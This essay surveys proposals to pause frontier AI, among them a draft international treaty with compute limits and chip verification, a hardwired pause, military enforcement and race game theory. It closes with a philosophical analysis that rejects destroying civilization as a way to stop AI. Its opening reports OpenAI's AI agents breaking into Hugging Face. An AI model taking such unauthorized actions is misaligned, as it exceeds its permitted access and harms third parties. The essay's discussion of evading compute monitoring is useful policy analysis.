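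In July, staff at several of those rivals signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced his company to pause its training. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, said people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

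Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

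Evaluators inside a company can report what it is doing, but the company still decides whether to stop and when to start again. The US government has also chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

### A pause by law

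A national law would be enforced through fines and courts, so companies would not have to rely on trusting each other. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government begin by ordering a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. The law could require companies to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models) for outside customers, which would leave none for training new models. The pause would end once other measures made it possible to resume training.

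This would stop American companies from racing each other, but it wouldn't bind anyone abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

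The AI Futures Project, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants an international deal. Its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, followed a forecast in which humanity doesn't survive. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary US–Chinese pause on frontier research while the industry prepares for safe development. In Axios' *First look* (2026), the group calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries continue slowly towards superintelligence instead of racing in secret. The companies would disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that outsiders could check their work. The plan would delay superintelligence, but the group still expects somebody to build it.

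### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their November 2025 report contains the full text of a proposed treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would limit the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Scher's team would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

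| Computation used | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training, which may use only listed techniques |
| Over $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Over $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban new models on that scale. People could keep using existing ones. The treaty's technical body could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

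The limits on training depend on controlling chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about \$500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. They would take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and about two years to perform $10^{24}$, so somebody with an unmonitored cluster just under the size limit could break the main rule only very slowly.

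Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips to check that nobody was training a large model inside the declared facilities. Another method is to slow the connections between chips, which exchange far more data during training than during inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing cables that carry about 400 gigabytes per second between server racks with ones that carry 100 megabytes per second. A data centre could still answer users' questions, but large-scale training would be much slower.

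*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips can't rule out research in secret data centres. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Each year without a treaty therefore makes verification harder, because more chips will already have been sold.

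Inspectors also need to know who is using a chip. Chinese companies have remotely used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. In *Nvidia hits pause on chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, Loizos cites an estimate that such data centres supply about 24% of China's AI computing power. The US Commerce Department has since closed the loophole that allowed this.

#### Restricting research

A limit on computation alone would soon become ineffective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to train today would take about $4\times10^{21}$ in five years, which is below the level that requires approval. Sixteen H100s could train it in about three days.

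The draft therefore restricts research into more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. This is close to Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The United States and China could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers would be entitled to asylum. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, few enough that governments could keep track of many of them. But they admit that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

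The treaty's proponents call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and accept that authoritarian governments could abuse the system for tracking researchers and computers. They answer that the present race carries a much greater risk of permanent tyranny, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. For anyone worried about cruelty by whoever controls the AI, this is one of the better arguments for the treaty.

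#### Violations and the end of the halt

If a country suspected another of cheating, it could request an inspection, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the draft treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The other country could still rely on its intelligence services, and a refusal would make it more suspicious. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft also allows military action as a last resort.

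The treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues say the halt might last decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the AI. A country could leave earlier with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would still face military action if it then tried to build a superintelligence.

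The draft's preamble warns of "the deaths of all people" but of nothing worse. The proposed conditions would still reduce some of the risk of the worst outcomes, because waiting for dependable alignment makes it less likely that somebody will launch a half-aligned AI. Scher and colleagues let world leaders decide whether to add a condition on the concentration of power, and they propose none on the treatment of digital minds.

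They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, so they also describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which is at most an early step of that kind.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 an interdisciplinary group of researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would rely less on monitoring how people use chips. Three of its members, all professors at Berkeley, explain it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Factories would stop making chips that can train the most advanced models and instead make chips that run models fast but are impractical for training them. Some of the new chips would have a single approved model built into their circuits. As the new chips became available,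 governments would phase out the old ones.

Companies already make chips with a particular model built in, but they sell poorly because a better model soon replaces it. A pause on new models would remove that problem. It would also prevent much of the hardware overhang that an ordinary pause creates, because the chips that piled up during the pause would be of little use for training afterward.

The Berkeley professors think countries would have trouble cheating on a large scale. Training a model well beyond Astra, OpenAI's leading model, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, the cheater would have to convince everyone that the chips were doing something else, such as inference for paying customers. Scientists could still use training chips for declared research in internationally supervised "scientific preserves".

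The group thinks the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency continued to triple every year, after ten years a job that once took 300,000 chips would take about five. A ten-year pause therefore depends on that trend slowing sharply. The trend might slow because researchers with few training chips can't run many experiments, but the MIRI draft doesn't rely on this and restricts the research directly.

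The professors warn that governments might lose patience, that a thorough census of existing chips would be needed, and that companies with approved models could become monopolists. They mention the existential threat from AI, but their case is about disruption to society and national security. They leave the decision to pause to policymakers and name no condition for ending it. The plan allows unlimited production of inference chips, so it wouldn't protect digital minds if the approved models turned out to be able to suffer.

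### Military enforcement

The best-known proposal for enforcing a halt by military force is in Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for the shutdown of all large clusters of AI chips. He wrote that members of the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence showed that a country outside it was building such a cluster, and that they should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange".

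Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that wouldn't stop developing advanced AI. He denied this in a note two days after his own article appeared. He wrote that he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and that the risk he meant was nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike. The wording of his article supports his denial. Vice's headline was less of a distortion than its claim about nuclear threats, because his article did say that governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

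Yudkowsky called for lawful force by governments, not private violence. He agreed with critics that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to be prepared to attack countries that had never signed its treaty, and he didn't expect governments to adopt the policy. He set no formal condition for ending the moratorium, but thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more. Although his argument was about extinction, he said in passing that developers might create conscious digital minds without knowing it, and that such minds should have rights.

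The MIRI draft sets out a legal procedure for using force. Any member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build a superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member taking it must say publicly what would end it. Members may not use it as a pretext for seizing territory or overthrowing a government, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell out these rules because they think a clear threat is more likely to deter violations, so that no member has to use force.

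The safeguards are weakest on the decision to attack, because the country that attacks judges the evidence itself and the Executive Council reviews the decision only afterwards. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A country outside the treaty also hasn't promised to tolerate an attack. Yudkowsky cites Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 as a precedent, and Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these cases don't show what would happen if the target were a nuclear power such as Russia.

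### Would rivals defect?

The main objection to an international halt is still that rivals would break it, because each gains by racing no matter what the others do. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, raises a related doubt about the most moderate proposals, in which the few countries able to build the most capable systems agree to a verified slowdown. It argues that geopolitics is destroying these countries' ability to make such a deal.

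Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that a moratorium can nevertheless be in a country's own interest. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to get superintelligence first, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control and causing a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe.

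A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss $1-W$ and a catastrophe $-C$. $W$ is the winner's advantage, so with $W=1$ the loser gets nothing. If $s$ is a state's probability of avoiding catastrophe when it wins (0.85 for racing, 1 for pausing), the expected value for state $i$ against state $j$ is

$$P_{\text{win}}\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C]+P_{\text{lose}}\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C].$$

The probability of winning depends on which state is ahead and on $\sigma$, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equally advanced states with $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. With these numbers, the formula gives the following values for one of the states.

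| What the states do | $C=1$ | $C=4$ | $C=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good ($C=1$), the critics are right. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 0.28, when they could have had 0.50 by both pausing. When a catastrophe is four times as bad ($C=4$), neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause, but a state that expects its rival to race should race too. Inspections can help in this case because the problem is trust. When it is ten times as bad ($C=10$), pausing is better even if the rival races.

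For equally advanced states, a mutual pause is stable when

$$C\ge\frac{W}{2(1-s)}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)-1,$$

with $s$ at 0.85. The threshold is about 1.6 with the numbers above. It falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage drops to 0.7, or if $\sigma$ doubles. Pausing against a racing rival is worthwhile only once $C$ exceeds about 8.9.

The result changes if one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both do the same thing. The leading state does best to pause if its rival pauses, even when a catastrophe would do very little harm. But the trailing state has a strong reason to cut corners, and it keeps racing until $C$ reaches about 3.6. An agreement would then have to make racing less attractive to the trailing state, for example by offering it a share of the benefits.

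#### What the model leaves out

In the formula, a mutual pause still ends with one state safely winning the race, so waiting costs nothing. That describes a careful race better than a halt. Suppose instead that both states stop completely and each values the result at $h$. A state that breaks the halt gets superintelligence without competition, which is worth $0.85-0.15C$, so the halt is stable when

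$$C\ge\frac{0.85-h}{0.15}.$$

$C$ has to be at least 2.3 if a state considers life without superintelligence half as good as a safe win, and at least 5.7 if it considers such a life no better than losing the race. A halt therefore requires more fear of catastrophe than the paper's own threshold of 1.6 implies.

Worst outcomes could supply it. Suppose a government considers extinction as bad as a safe win is good, but thinks that one in 15 catastrophes would be a hundred times worse than extinction. The average catastrophe then has a cost of

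$$C=\frac{14\times1+1\times100}{15}=7.6,$$

which is enough to make even the costlier kind of halt stable. But this works only if governments believe in such outcomes and care about the victims. A government that cares only about its own citizens would ignore the suffering of digital workers in another galaxy.

The outcome depends on what each government believes about $C$. Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried, and cite open letters, opinion polls, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. This evidence is weak, because a government can found an institute without being willing to give up a race, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The model also treats each state as a single rational actor, although leaders facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term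 interest. It includes only two states, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

Because the states choose only once, neither can respond if the other cheats. The Berkeley professors think this is a reason for optimism about their hardwired pause. In a repeated game, a country that cheats today loses the benefits of later cooperation, and that loss can outweigh what it gained. But a country that secretly gets a superintelligence first may never face another round. Punishment can deter it only if the others discover the project while they can still stop it.

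The time available to stop a defector depends on when the pause begins and what the agreement leaves in place. *AI breakout time* argues that a later pause leaves less time, because each new model speeds up work on its successor. This is a problem for Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and pause just before the end. Scher and colleagues say that a country might break out quickly if it still had its AI chips, but might need a decade or more if the world had dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to leave chips in use because of the benefits, and trusted inspectors to notice a violation in time.

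### The record of nuclear non-proliferation

Supporters of a treaty often point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Critics reply that it binds only the countries that sign it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues accept these facts but note that the treaty is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear powers. Limiting the number counts as success for nuclear weapons because the world can survive a ninth nuclear power, but a halt on superintelligence might fail the first time anyone broke it. For this reason, the MIRI draft includes a right to act against countries that never signed.

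The NPT also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI treaty would require more of its most powerful members, since the United States and China would have to stop their own work. The old objection to den Otter's nuclear example, that nonproliferation began after the bomb existed, applies to the NPT too. Scher and colleagues cite the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a case where governments acted in advance. But that ban covers using and transferring the weapons, not developing them, and armies lost little by accepting it.

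The nuclear record supports a delay more than a permanent halt. The NPT had been in force for 36 years when North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. If an equally imperfect AI treaty held for that long, it would outlast the 30 years Yudkowsky thought alignment might need.

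## Does the argument imply that destroying civilization would be the best way to stop AI?

The argument for a halt does not by itself imply that destroying civilization would be the best way to stop AI. That conclusion also requires assuming that no peaceful way of stopping AI would work well enough and that an act is right whenever it has the highest expected value. Few people who want a halt accept both assumptions.

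The conclusion is most tempting to someone who has just seen how treaties can fail. North Korea built a nuclear bomb despite one, and a single superintelligence built in secret might be enough to cause disaster. Such a person might reason as follows. Advanced AI has some chance of causing an outcome so bad that building it is worse, on average, than everyone dying. Each government gains by racing, so one of them will eventually build it. If industrial civilization ended, nobody could build it, whether or not they had signed a treaty. Billions of people would die, but if building AI is worse than everyone dying, it is presumably also worse than most people dying, so ending civilization is the lesser evil.

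The example with invented numbers shows how bad a worst outcome has to be for this to get started. Building AI now has a 50% chance of a good future, worth 100, and a 1% chance of a worst outcome, worth $-W$. Extinction is worth 0. Extinction therefore ranks above building AI now when

$$0.01\,W>0.50\times100,$$

that is, when $W$ is over 5,000, or 50 times as bad as the good future is good.

The threshold depends just as much on the probability of a worst outcome. $W$ has to exceed 50,000 if that probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, but only 1,000 if it is 5%. Nobody knows which side of the threshold we are on. A total utilitarian who puts $W$ near 100 would be far below it. Many suffering-focused views imply a $W$ far above 5,000, and for a strict negative utilitarian, any risk of suffering makes building AI worse than extinction.

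### The options between building AI and extinction

Extinction can be better than building AI now without being the best option. The table below adds extinction and a halt on AI development to the earlier example. The halt has a 50% chance of failing, in which case somebody builds AI at today's odds.

| Option | Worst outcome at −1,000 | Worst outcome at −10,000 | Worst outcome at −20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
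| Build now | 40 | −50 | −150 |
| Build after a delay | 55 | 10 | −40 |
| Lasting halt | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Halt with an even chance of failing | 30 | −15 | −65 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lasting halt scores higher than extinction in every column, because people are alive and there is no superintelligence to harm them. So extinction can't be the best option while a lasting halt is available, however bad the worst outcome is. The delay also scores higher than extinction, unless the worst outcome is valued below −12,000.

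But the extreme claim doesn't require a peaceful halt to be impossible. A halt with a 50% chance of failing is worse than extinction once the worst outcome is valued below −7,000. If the worst outcome is valued at −10,000, a halt needs at least a 71% chance of holding to be better than extinction, and at −100,000 it needs at least 98%. The missing premise is therefore that no halt would be reliable enough and no delay would improve the odds enough, which is easier to believe than that a halt is impossible.

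But destruction has to meet the same test. Most people who discuss the claim have a collapse in mind, and a collapse has survivors who might rebuild. Suppose the survivors' lives add nothing to the score, and that a collapse fails to prevent AI with probability $c$. With the worst outcome at −10,000, it is worth $-50c$. It then beats the unreliable halt, at −15, only if $c$ is below 30%, and it can't beat the delay, at 10, even if $c$ is zero. (Critics doubt that a collapse would hold anything like that well.)

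Some people believe the missing premise, or something close to it. Yudkowsky once said in an online conversation that neither a handful of cooperating projects nor a handful of major governments could prevent somebody else from building AGI between three months and two years later, unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it. His later TIME article proposed a worldwide agreement, so he can't have thought a halt was impossible in principle, although he didn't expect governments to adopt the proposal.

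The premise also decided an early forum argument about which AI projects deserve support. One commenter valued a Friendly AI at 1,000 and an Unfriendly one at −4,000, and concluded that people should support a project only if it had more than an 80% chance of producing a Friendly AI, since

$$0.8\times1000=0.2\times4000.$$

One reply was that this compares the project with building no AI at all. If some other project would build one instead, the right comparison is with the average project, and a 60% chance might be excellent. Another reply was that keeping the world as it is today is not an option, and that this is the whole difficulty. For anyone who agrees, the lasting halt drops out of the table above and extinction moves up one place.

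*What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a forum post from before ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses, shows that many options remain even on very gloomy assumptions. It supposes that AGI is coming soon and that the first one will certainly be misaligned. One option it considers is spending more on alignment research. If current spending is \$100 million a year and progress grows with the square root of spending, then \$2 billion a year would buy 22 years' worth of progress in five, though the post admits that these numbers are guesses. It also suggests persuading OpenAI and other leading researchers not to deploy a misaligned AI, extending export controls to technical data as well as hardware, turning public opinion against AGI, and having the United States back research norms with the tools it uses against nuclear proliferation, from sanctions to war.

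Readers found problems with most of these. Export controls on hardware might push rivals towards more efficient algorithms, and governments rarely restrict a technology before it has done visible harm. One reader disliked tyrannical policy but would have supported an agreement between NATO and China to dismantle supercomputers and close chip factories. This reader thought nobody else would support it, and wasn't sure that governments would coordinate even if godlike aliens forbade AGI on pain of eternal suffering. If they wouldn't, convincing governments that the worst outcomes are real wouldn't be enough to get a halt.

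AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists common reasons for dismissing a slowdown. One is that it's practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone a large part of humanity. This is less convincing now that senior scientists at several leading companies have signed a statement about pacing the frontier, and it only ever showed that persuasion is hard. Other reasons are that a world without powerful AI would eventually die with the sun, that faster progress may be smoother and so safer, and that people may do their best safety work just before they build the dangerous system. These reasons count at least as strongly against a collapse of civilization as against a treaty, because a collapse would stop progress more abruptly and do more damage to safety research. Somebody who rejects a halt for these reasons therefore can't consistently support destroying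 civilization instead.

### Jokes, thought experiments and a few doubtful cases

People have mostly made this claim as a joke or as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that discredits premises by drawing an absurd conclusion from them. Nearly all the well-known examples are about extinction rather than anything worse.

In a forum discussion held when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, one poster considered whether fewer attempts to build AI would be safer, and wrote that if slowing development is good, "probably the best thing of all is just to destroy ...". One reader took this as an example of what happens when people take ideas too seriously. Another objected that the aim was to prevent Unfriendly AI from destroying civilization. A third replied that the aim was to prevent the destruction of all life, and that a low-tech world with people and animals might be better than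 a high-tech world that risked losing everything. This reply compares collapse with extinction and does not address outcomes worse than extinction.

One commenter disagreed with all of the post except the part about destroying civilization, and defended that part with an analogy. A terrorist will blow up a city if the first egg that any child finds in an Easter egg hunt is speckled. Killing only some of the children wouldn't help, because the others would keep looking, so "you need to kill all of them". The commenter then listed problems with the analogy. Somebody might explain the danger to the children, or overpower the terrorist. The commenter also likened the Singularity Institute's plan, which was to build a Friendly AI first, to putting a beautiful blue egg in plain sight near the starting line, and thought that was a good idea too. Each of these would save the city without killing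 a child, so the analogy supports destroying civilization only if none of them would work.

When challenged, the commenter said the exemption for collapse was "somewhat" facetious. Their serious point was that Friendliness is a problem for mathematicians and philosophers, whereas building AGI probably also requires technology, so a collapse would delay AGI more than it would delay work on Friendliness. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in his argument about economic growth, but he applied it to slower growth in a functioning society, which still has mathematicians with time to think.

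A second commenter in that discussion worried that some readers weren't joking. The commenter wrote that if killing most people now gave humanity a thousand years to solve Friendly AI, and then $10^{100}$ years of paradise, "some people here would follow through on it". This was a guess about other people, and nobody in the exchange said they would do it. The benefit in this scenario is a huge amount of happiness, which appeals to a total utilitarian but not to a negative utilitarian.

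The clearest statement of the claim is in a comment on *What would we do if alignment were futile?*. The commenter argues that anyone who firmly holds four beliefs should work to bring about a nuclear war between great powers, since humanity would very probably survive it. The beliefs are that AGI is coming very fast, that alignment research has basically no chance of succeeding in time, that an unaligned AGI would quickly kill everyone, and that some form of consequentialism (judging acts only by their results) is correct. The commenter attributes these beliefs to Yudkowsky and doesn't claim to hold any of them. People usually write a reductio that way, but the comment could also be a recommendation.

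The attribution of the fourth belief is doubtful, because Yudkowsky has long argued that, among humans, the end does not justify the means. The inference also has the gap described above, because the four beliefs don't address whether people could stop AI in some other way. The main replier focused on that gap, arguing that "we can do better than starting a nuclear war", which would only delay the problem and probably leave civilization in a worse position to solve it. The replier preferred to limit the world's computing power, by government force if necessary, and to use the time for alignment research, human enhancement and better ways of governing. Somebody else warned that this could leave a hardware overhang once people rebuilt the computers. Both repliers raised practical objections, and neither said that mass killing is wrong.

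Elsewhere in the same discussion, a fear of worst outcomes led to a much milder conclusion, a rule about what to build. One person suggested that, if alignment is hopeless, people should at least build an Unfriendly AI that does interesting things and enjoys them. Someone replied that this might create s-risks, and that people who don't know how to align an AI should avoid creating conscious minds altogether.

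#### How many deaths?

A tweet by Yudkowsky caused a more serious dispute. A Twitter user said he had gestured at nuclear risk and asked him, "How many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI?" He answered that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. As long as that was true, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the tweet because he worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

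In a later forum exchange, his critics mostly accepted that he wasn't advocating one, but they thought the tweet showed that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI, which is a fair reading. His defenders said that nuclear powers make the same sort of trade-off when they threaten to retaliate. The critics answered that governments commit to retaliation to avoid ever having to carry it out. Preferring devastation to AGI is different because it's a judgment about which is worse.

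If AGI is certain to kill everyone, it is hard to fault the judgment that a war with survivors would be less terrible. So the dispute was about whether that certainty is justified. One defender compared careless AI development to juggling vials of smallpox in a crowded square, where near-certainty about the result is reasonable. A critic replied that scientists have a well-tested theory of how smallpox spreads but nothing comparable for superintelligence.

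The answer also depends heavily on the standard in the tweet. Suppose a war killed 7 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive and definitely prevented AGI. Judged by how many living people die, the war would be the lesser evil only if AGI had more than an 85% chance of killing everyone. A 1% chance would be enough if all that matters is whether humanity can still reach the stars, and the survivors are sure to recover. Yudkowsky's answer requires only enough survivors for humanity to recover, and gives no weight to how many other people die. It's a very short answer to a hostile question, so it may not be his full view. But someone who did hold that standard would be closer to concluding that civilization should be destroyed than the argument for a halt requires.

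#### Barnett's parody

Three days after Yudkowsky's article appeared, Matthew Barnett, who opposes a pause, published an April Fools' post that rewrote it almost line by line. *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology* (Barnett, 2023) says a moratorium on training would be an improvement on the margin but asks for too little. It demands that people give up sharpened stones and forget how to make fire, and that each generation eat less than the last, in case natural selection makes people cleverer. It argues each time that a single exception raises the probability that somebody will rebuild civilization within the next few thousand years and start training large models again.

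Readers took the joke further. One pointed out that people could still *think* about technology. Another wanted to ban all goal-directed behaviour, including going out for milk. Others proposed sterilizing the planet so that intelligence couldn't evolve again, and then destroying the universe, though somebody noted that this would leave the other timelines untouched.

The joke is a good reductio of the view that preventing AI outweighs every cost. On that view, any remaining chance of AI justifies one more sacrifice, and some chance always remains, so there is no natural point at which to stop. The objection doesn't apply to an argument that gives the harm a finite value and compares it with the costs. In the table above, a worst outcome valued at −1,000 is bad enough to make the delay more attractive, but not nearly bad enough to favour extinction.

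One reader thought that there was "something to this parody". She was alarmed by arguments in which a horrifying scenario of unknown probability always outweighs a certain and serious harm, with no limit on how much people should destroy to feel safe. She compared this to shooting your own child in case it grows up to kill you. She preferred actions that might reduce the uncertain danger and whose known effects are good anyway, such as increasing funding for AI safety.

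A few readers took the parody for a real proposal, and one posted the title of Kaczynski's manifesto. Kaczynski, the only real advocate in this history, wanted industrial society to collapse and murdered people for that cause. He argued mainly from human freedom and wild nature, so his example shows that someone can want a collapse without any argument about worst outcomes.

### The world destruction argument

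Moral philosophers discussed a version of this problem decades before anyone worried about s-risks. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper suggested that governments should aim to reduce suffering rather than to increase happiness. Ninian Smart replied in a two-page paper, *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using the weapon would end all human suffering, so if minimizing suffering is the only duty, the ruler has a duty to kill everyone. Smart thought this was a good reason to reject the theory that minimizing suffering is all that matters. Philosophers now call this the world destruction argument.

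Smart's case closes the gap in the AI version of the argument, but only by assuming strict negative utilitarianism. The lasting halt beats extinction in the table because it scores +20, and those 20 points come from lives that are good on balance. A strict negative utilitarian can't count them. A world without AI still has cancer, grief and factory farms, so this person scores the halt below zero and puts extinction first, even without a premise that treaties fail. But the conclusion doesn't depend on AI either, because the same theory already implied it in 1958, and AI only adds a larger amount of suffering to prevent. Reached this way, the extreme conclusion is a consequence of strict negative utilitarianism, and somebody can support a halt on AI without accepting that theory.

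Milder suffering-focused views fall in between. Someone who thinks suffering counts ten times as much as happiness might still judge most lives worth living, and would then rank a lasting halt above extinction. Smart's conclusion is much harder to avoid for someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for one case of torture, because the world already contains torture.

In *The World Destruction Argument* (2021), the philosopher Simon Knutsson gives the best-known reply on behalf of negative utilitarians, which is that traditional utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, face a similar objection. Suppose somebody could kill everyone painlessly and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines, who would be slightly happier in total. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right, because on this theory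 the deaths matter only through their effect on the total. If 8 billion people can each expect 50 units of happiness, the total is 400 billion. Replacing them with 8 billion beings who can each expect 51 raises it to 408 billion.

A traditional utilitarian might object that nobody can make such replacements, whereas the suffering that motivates Smart's ruler already exists. But the ruler's weapon is imaginary too, so the two cases are about equally far-fetched. AI may even make the replacement case less far-fetched than the ruler's, because letting a large enough population of happy digital minds replace humanity would increase total wellbeing.

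Knutsson's reply shows that Smart's objection isn't a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. It doesn't show that negative utilitarianism is true or that destroying the world would be right. Anybody who thinks that killing everyone would be monstrous in both cases can use the two objections together against the idea that the best total determines what people may do.

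### Ways of avoiding the conclusion

The most direct answer is that killing innocent people as a means to a better future violates their rights, so it's wrong even if the calculation favours it. The people who would die in a collapse haven't threatened anyone, and most of them have nothing to do with AI, so killing them wouldn't be self-defence. If the ban on such killing is absolute, it rules out destroying civilization however large $W$ is.

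Many philosophers find absolute bans on killing too rigid and think they give way when the stakes are high enough. They would allow somebody to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save a million. This view doesn't by itself justify destroying civilization to prevent worst outcomes, even though those outcomes have the highest stakes anyone has described. The cases that persuade people to relax the ban are ones in which the disaster is otherwise certain and the killing is sure to prevent it. In the AI example, the chance of the disaster is 1%, and nobody knows whether destruction would prevent it. Somebody can think that killing one to save a million is permissible and still reject killing billions on those terms.

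Another answer is to change how the outcomes add up by setting a floor on how bad any outcome can be. In the example, extinction never ranks above building AI now if the floor is anywhere above −5,000, but someone still has to choose the floor.

The commenter with the Easter eggs blamed the whole problem on a failure to discount future benefits and harms, that is, to give them less weight the further off they are. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless paradise is worth about 33 years of it today. If it starts only after a thousand years, it's worth roughly a ten-thousandth of a second, which is too little for anyone to kill for. The commenter thought this matched how most people feel, since they care about their grandchildren but hardly at all about descendants ten generations on. A sceptic in the discussion answered that the danger from AI might be only decades away, so it would keep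 much of its weight under ordinary discounting. A worse problem for anyone concerned with suffering is that the same rate makes a thousand years of torment count for almost nothing if it starts late enough. Many philosophers see no reason why the date of somebody's agony should matter in itself.

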